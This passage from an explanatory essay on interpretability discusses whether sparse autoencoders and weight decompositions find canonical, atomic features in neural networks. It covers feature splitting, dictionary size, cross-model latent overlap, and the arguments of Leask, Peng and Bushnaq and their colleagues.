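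This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose one piece read "blue" only for squares and another only for circles. On a blue square, the second piece would count as unnecessary, so the adversary could leave it in. The output would then contain too much blue unless the second piece ignored the square's colour entirely.

To test this, the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main run. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity stayed about the same. They also trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they increased the transcoders' dictionary size from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

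A stable count suggests that the analyst's choice of size doesn't determine how finely the network divides, but it doesn't prove that each run finds the same pieces. The pieces also withstand only a limited search by the adversary. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces changes the output drastically.

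Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a principled measure of how simple a computation is. They minimize the description of the weights used on an input, which is only a stand-in for the description of the computation. In a footnote, they add that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Decomposing weight matrices does not by itself produce a dictionary of activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) criticizes earlier weight-based methods for leaving the two unconnected, and looks for sparse causal links between weight components and the activation features they read or write. Such links could test whether the network reads a given latent as a unit.

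### Does a canonical basis exist?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Their small dictionaries missed information that larger ones contained, and many latents in their large dictionary split into further parts. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

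The definitions above support this view more than the experiments do, because the definitions conflict even in simple cases. Which basis is useful also depends on the purpose. A latent for "Einstein" is convenient for finding texts about Einstein, but someone who wants to remove "German" from a model's activations needs a separate latent for "German".

A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argued that an autoencoder with composed latents has still found the right features, only divided differently from how the model uses them. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since every feature is some combination of them, and that the whole task is to find the right combinations. The commenter then called it moot whether a model thinks in terms of "red square" or of "red" and "square". On this view, researchers are only translating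 the model's own language, and nothing is lost because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of "red". That sum is easy with two shapes, but for "starts with S" it could involve thousands of words, and researchers would have to know which latents to include.

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models and did not test very large autoencoders. Their evidence is about what autoencoders find, so the network itself may still contain canonical units. It would count against their view if a dictionary's common latents stopped splitting as it grew and separate training runs reproduced the dictionary. About 70% of directions persist from width 4,096 upward, which is a step towards that result, but agreement in much wider dictionaries is still low.

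Peng and colleagues argue for atoms. Their theorem shows that if a sufficiently rich sparse description exists, it is rigid, and smaller dictionaries should recover its most common parts. Disagreement between autoencoders then reflects rare features, too few latents, or too low a limit on how many latents can be active at once. They found that larger dictionaries keep a similar number of broad latents and add a longer tail of specific ones. By contrast, clusters from k-means, a method that sorts texts into groups, became smaller as their number grew.

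They also compared the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models, which come from different companies. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher across the two models, including latents for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs. This overlap is hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary. But both autoencoders were trained on the same texts, in which the same features occur together, so both could have learned the same sums of those features.

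Peng and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. They note that a sceptic could take the strength of its conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, which the theorem assumes. It would count against their theory if common latents kept splitting each time the width doubled, even with enough latents active, or if lost general features never returned.

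If later layers read a persistent direction as two separate parts, then persistence isn't enough to make it atomic. This test won't work on the embedding models, because the embedding is their final output and no later layers read it. Users typically compare two embeddings by their dot product or cosine, which don't change when both vectors are rotated in the same way, so this use favours no particular directions. The test needs an intermediate layer of a language model, where later weights read some directions and not others.
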